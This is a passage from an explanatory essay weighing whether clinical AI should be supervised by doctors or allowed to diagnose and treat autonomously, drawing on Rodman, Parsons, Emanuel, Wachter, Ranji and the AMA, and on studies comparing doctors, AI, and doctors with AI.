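Searching the record is harder, and AMIE was not tested on it. Brodeur and colleagues cite early work in which AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, extracted useful information from health records. But in the test where models had to request clinical information one item at a time, even the best fell well short of a full score. Rodman's view that models are weak investigators therefore still looked fair in 2026, though newer models were doing better.

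Rodman did not include image reading in his June list, and it would be a weak argument for the doctor's role. Arjun Manrai, a senior co-author of the *Science* study, told Harvard Magazine in April that the team was seeing rapidly improving results on images. Models had already outscored ward doctors in the Johannesburg study, which included scans. Schwamm says that AI can find heart conditions from patterns that cardiologists can't see in an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

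Examining patients and noticing hesitation in their voices look safer from AI for now. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, said in Digital Health's *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (2026) that AI can't recognise the subtle cues in posture and body language. Brodeur and colleagues expect this to change. They suggest that an AI scribe, which listens to the visit to write the notes, could pass on a patient's tone of voice and the findings a doctor says aloud. A model could also assess some signs through a device's camera, though a camera can't feel an abdomen. The AMIE study tested none of these proposals.

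### The human relationship

The best-known statement of the other argument is that people want other people to guide them through life-or-death decisions. Harvard Magazine attributes it to Manrai, while Fortune, citing The Guardian, attributes it to Rodman. Either way, it fits what Rodman told WNYC about medicine as a "deep human relationship". Other doctors make similar points in The Star. Schwamm thinks a doctor should look patients in the eye when telling them how long they have to live, and Jeffrey Linder, an internist at Northwestern, talks about getting to know patients' values and families over the years.

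Accuracy has no bearing on this, but how people respond to AI does. Patients in the AMIE study often described the system as empathetic, and their attitudes to AI improved after a single chat. Jonathan Chen, Rodman's colleague in the earlier trials, uses a chatbot to rehearse conversations about feeding tubes for dying patients, and is uncomfortable with how good it is. But fewer than half of AMIE's patients thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. If people mainly want to feel heard, a model may be enough for many of them. It is less likely to satisfy those who want someone who knows them and will take responsibility for the decision.

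Many patients don't have such a person now. Bodenheimer and colleagues report that only 43% of American adults have a long-term relationship with a primary care clinician, and the average patient gets 18 minutes of a doctor's time a year, according to Rodman's essay. AI could free up more time, but health systems will decide how to use it. In Harvard Medical School's *Machine healing* (2025), Rodman worried that "things might not change that much" unless medicine rethinks how it is organised.

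The relationship also doesn't have to be with a diagnostician. A nurse practitioner can know a patient for twenty years, and Rodman's plan would give nurse practitioners more of primary care. His argument is a good one for keeping people in medicine but a weaker defence of the physician's role in diagnosis.

### How firm is the denial?

Rodman told Narang that replacing doctors is "not at all what I think it's capable of". He had sounded less certain in April, when Harvard Magazine asked him about the results. He said of the eventual split between people and AI, "I don't a priori know what that will be".

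The two statements are compatible if the June one is about the whole job and the systems of 2026, and the April one is about how individual tasks will eventually be divided. Doctors could lose a good many tasks without being replaced. But in June Rodman was also quite definite about which tasks models do badly, and he based what he said about calling colleagues and noticing hesitation on clinical experience, not on a head-to-head trial.

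But he stressed to Harvard Gazette that the red-light category "might change in the future as technology develops". The AMIE paper goes further and suggests that AI agents may one day assess patients and make decisions autonomously in certain clinical scenarios, once more studies have shown where this is safe. Rodman is its last author, so he is unlikely to think that every diagnosis will always need a physician. His denial makes more sense as a judgement of what models could do in 2026.

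## Accountability, supervision and the case for AI without doctors

Rodman's most recent argument for keeping doctors is that someone has to take responsibility when a decision goes wrong, however good the models become. He was already raising this point when *Science* published the emergency room results in April 2026. Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, reports at second hand Rodman's remark that no formal framework of accountability exists for AI diagnoses.

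Rodman was also queasy about how people might use the results. In Harvard Magazine, he said he did not want "AI doctor companies" to cut doctors out or keep their supervision to a minimum, and he did not think the results supported that.

They don't, since nobody's care depended on o1's answers. But a company with better evidence could overcome this objection, so Rodman needed another reason to keep a doctor in charge.

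### Who answers for the decision

He gave one in October 2026, in a commentary for the *Annals of Internal Medicine* with Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes it at length. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records. Their argument is about the next step, choosing tests, treatment and follow-up. Guidelines rest on trials in particular groups, and many patients differ from those groups because they have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or other goals. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and Parsons and Rodman write that "someone must answer for that deviation".

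The lung nodule that Rodman discussed in 2025 is one such case. A doctor who orders a scan because the patient dreads a biopsy accepts some risk of missing a cancer. Another doctor might reasonably decide differently, and if the nodule proves malignant, the patient can ask the first doctor to explain the decision.

Parsons and Rodman call this accountability the clinician's "enduring role". They add the conditions that the clinician must still reason about the decision and have a stake in the outcome. They also think this stake improves the decision. A doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again considers what would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

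The commentary makes a moral claim and an empirical one. The moral claim is that patients should have a person who answers for what happens to them, and more accurate models would not weaken it. The empirical claim is that people with something to lose make better decisions. This could be wrong, since fear of blame can also push doctors towards tests and treatments that a patient doesn't need. The argument is mainly for keeping doctors as the people who decide what to do, so it would still hold if AI made every diagnosis.

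It also leaves open how to share responsibility with the companies and hospitals that supply the AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief on this from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, as giving physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use.

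A legal shield is hard to reconcile with Rodman's argument. If doctors deserve the final say because they answer for the decision, protecting them from liability weakens their claim to it. A doctor can fairly be held responsible for her own judgement but not for a hidden fault in the software, though the two are hard to separate in practice. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes the physician Robert Wachter on a question he discussed with the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello. Mello asks whether it is fair that the patient will sue the doctor when a model makes a serious mistake after being right the last 20 times, by which point the doctor has learned to trust it.

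### Deskilling and supervision

Rodman has a related worry about young doctors. On WNYC in March 2026, he said that part of medical training is learning to think like a doctor. Trainees who hand much of that thinking to AI early in their careers may never learn to do it themselves, or to recognise when the AI's advice doesn't make sense. The risk is greater because the advice is usually good, which gives trainees little reason to work through cases alone. He guessed that all his residents use AI tools that search the medical literature.

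Rodman did not say in the interview how this would affect supervision, but it could seriously weaken it. A supervising doctor makes care safer only by noticing when the model is wrong. Doctors who had learned by accepting its suggestions could be fully qualified and legally responsible, and still be unable to do this. They would approve every decision, but the AI would in practice be unsupervised. They would also fail the condition that Parsons and Rodman set, since they would not really be reasoning about the decision.

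There is some evidence of deskilling. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions a decline in skill among endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. But these doctors already had the skill, and testing Rodman's fear that trainees will never acquire it would require following trainees for years.

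Rodman's proposed remedy is to change medical training. *Tool or Teammate?* (Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 conference where teams from eight American medical schools discussed how to teach with generative AI. Participants disagreed about whether AI is a tool or a member of the clinical team. The preprint recommends protecting some practice without AI, and discusses how to assess students who always have access to it. Its main principle is that "accountability, not capability" should govern how AI enters training. So a school should not stop teaching a task just because a model does it well, if its graduates will have to answer for the result. But if the model is better than the trainee, patients could get worse decisions while trainees practise without it, unless someone checks their work.

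### The argument for autonomous AI

In August 2026, the bioethicist and former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, made the opposite case in *JAMA*. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* supports clinical AI that diagnoses or treats without a physician approving each decision. It argues that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. The four do not expect AI to take over surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures soon.

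Two of the four have money at stake. According to Medical Economics, Neal Khosla is chief executive of the AI healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. Vinod Khosla's follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, discloses his investment in a primary care start-up that his son co-founded, where doctors supervise AI assistants. These interests are a reason to look closely at the evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

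The argument starts from the claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. In one supporting study of 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated how well the patient's complaint was drawn out, and gave favourable ratings to an earlier version of Google's AMIE 97% of the time and to doctors 50% of the time. In another, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, and at lower cost, though the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

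The best evidence about treatment comes from a 2023 randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Participants who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial involved real patients, but adjusting a dose is a narrow task with a clear target.

The second premise is that once AI is consistently better than doctors, a doctor who corrects its work will make the results worse. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that combining people and AI improved performance when people were better than AI, but did worse than AI alone when AI was better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. That supports the weaker claim that the doctor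 is unnecessary, not that the doctor makes the results worse.

They give two reasons for the effect. People often override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Doctors may also lose the skill they would need to correct the algorithm. They cite chess as a precedent. Computers overtook the best players around the turn of the century, and by 2017 a computer alone could beat the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a medical AI may lack information that a doctor could find by examining the patient.

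They also expect models to keep improving while doctors' skills decline. They conclude from all this that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes this forecast and their call for new approaches to liability, regulation, payment and medical education.

Rodman and the *JAMA* paper therefore both warn of deskilling but draw opposite conclusions from it. He wants to protect doctors' skills so that they can supervise AI, while the paper argues that medicine should stop depending on those skills. Better training would help his case only up to a point. The doctors in the 2024 diagnostic trial had done most of their training before ChatGPT existed, and GPT-4 alone still outscored those who used it.

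### The replies

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that doctors have to stay in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. That question appeals to people's intuitions, which may change. His stronger argument was that performing a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine. In a framework published the same week, the AMA similarly accepts that individual tasks will change, but assigns doctors lasting responsibilities such as human connection and clinical judgement. Neither argument addresses the evidence that doctors can make an AI's decisions worse.

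In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a hospital medicine specialist, questions what the studies measure. He draws on decades of work on healthcare quality, which distinguishes processes, such as following a guideline, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have often improved processes without improving outcomes. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect the main outcome, the rate of treatment failure.

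The objection is a good one, especially when applied to "guideline-concordant" treatment. If Parsons and Rodman are right that good doctors often depart from guidelines, a study that scores treatment by whether it follows them will count some good decisions as mistakes. But the Kenyan trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so its result is also disappointing for the supervised care that Rodman prefers. Emanuel could reply that the trial provides no evidence about AI working alone.

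Wachter had argued in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and AI alone would provide the "economy class". He agreed with the *JAMA* article that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already selected the facts of a case. He doubted that it would do as well when it has to get the facts from patients, and cited Andrew Bean's study, in which models did much worse with ordinary people than with vignettes. Wachter (2026) published a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They point out that Bean's participants were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One read that the patient had the worst headache of their life and told the AI about a "bad headache", a mistake a real patient would be unlikely to make.

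Their better evidence is Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patient and could read the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse. The AI collected the facts itself, so Wachter's objection doesn't apply. Ranji's still does, because Zeltzer and colleagues compared recommendations, not patients' outcomes.

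Wachter now expects AI to learn to make sense of messy cases, but he still thinks Emanuel and Baker-Butler neglect what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. He compares doctors to doormen, whose other services people may notice only after a machine has taken over opening the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths, while doctors in the United States make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year.

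### What trials could decide

Rodman's trials offer evidence for both sides. The 2024 diagnostic trial supports the claim that involving a doctor worsens the result, and his reading of its chat logs is consistent with the explanation that experts distrust algorithms. The later trials fit this account less well. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about as well as the model alone on management, and nearly as well on diagnosis once the researchers had redesigned the system. The harm from involving a doctor may therefore depend on how the system presents its advice.

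But neither of those trials showed doctors with AI doing better than AI alone, as they would have to if accuracy were the reason for supervision. All three also used GPT-4, and a stronger model would leave doctors fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to overrule. The *Science* study tested reasoning models alone, so it can't show whether doctors would improve the models' answers or make them worse.

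The clinic study of AMIE is more encouraging for Rodman, because the clinicians' plans were more practical than AMIE's. But the study was too small, and its patients too carefully chosen, to show which arrangement is safer.

Both sides want more testing with real patients. Rodman and his co-authors wrote in *Science* of an "urgent need for prospective trials", which would enrol patients in advance and track their outcomes. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who says the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven", and Emanuel, who acknowledges that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical settings. To settle the dispute, a trial would have to compare doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone, and count missed emergencies, unnecessary tests and harm to patients as well as correct diagnoses.

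The third group is the hardest to arrange, which Emanuel attributes to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. epocrates notes that current rules on regulation and liability are written for care that a human supervises, and that insurers have no category for care without a clinician. Even so, an AI system in Utah prescribes medicine without a physician involved, according to Angelo, despite physicians' warnings about the risk. A trial could begin more cautiously, with a doctor watching and intervening only in an emergency, as in the AMIE study.

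If such a trial found that AI alone harmed fewer patients than AI supervised by a doctor, the moral claim about accountability would still hold, but keeping the doctor would mean accepting avoidable harm so that a person could answer for each decision. Emanuel and Baker-Butler already compare keeping the doctor to refusing driverless cars. A hospital could instead name a doctor to answer for the system as a whole without approving its decisions, but that would not satisfy Parsons and Rodman, who want the clinician to reason about each patient's care.
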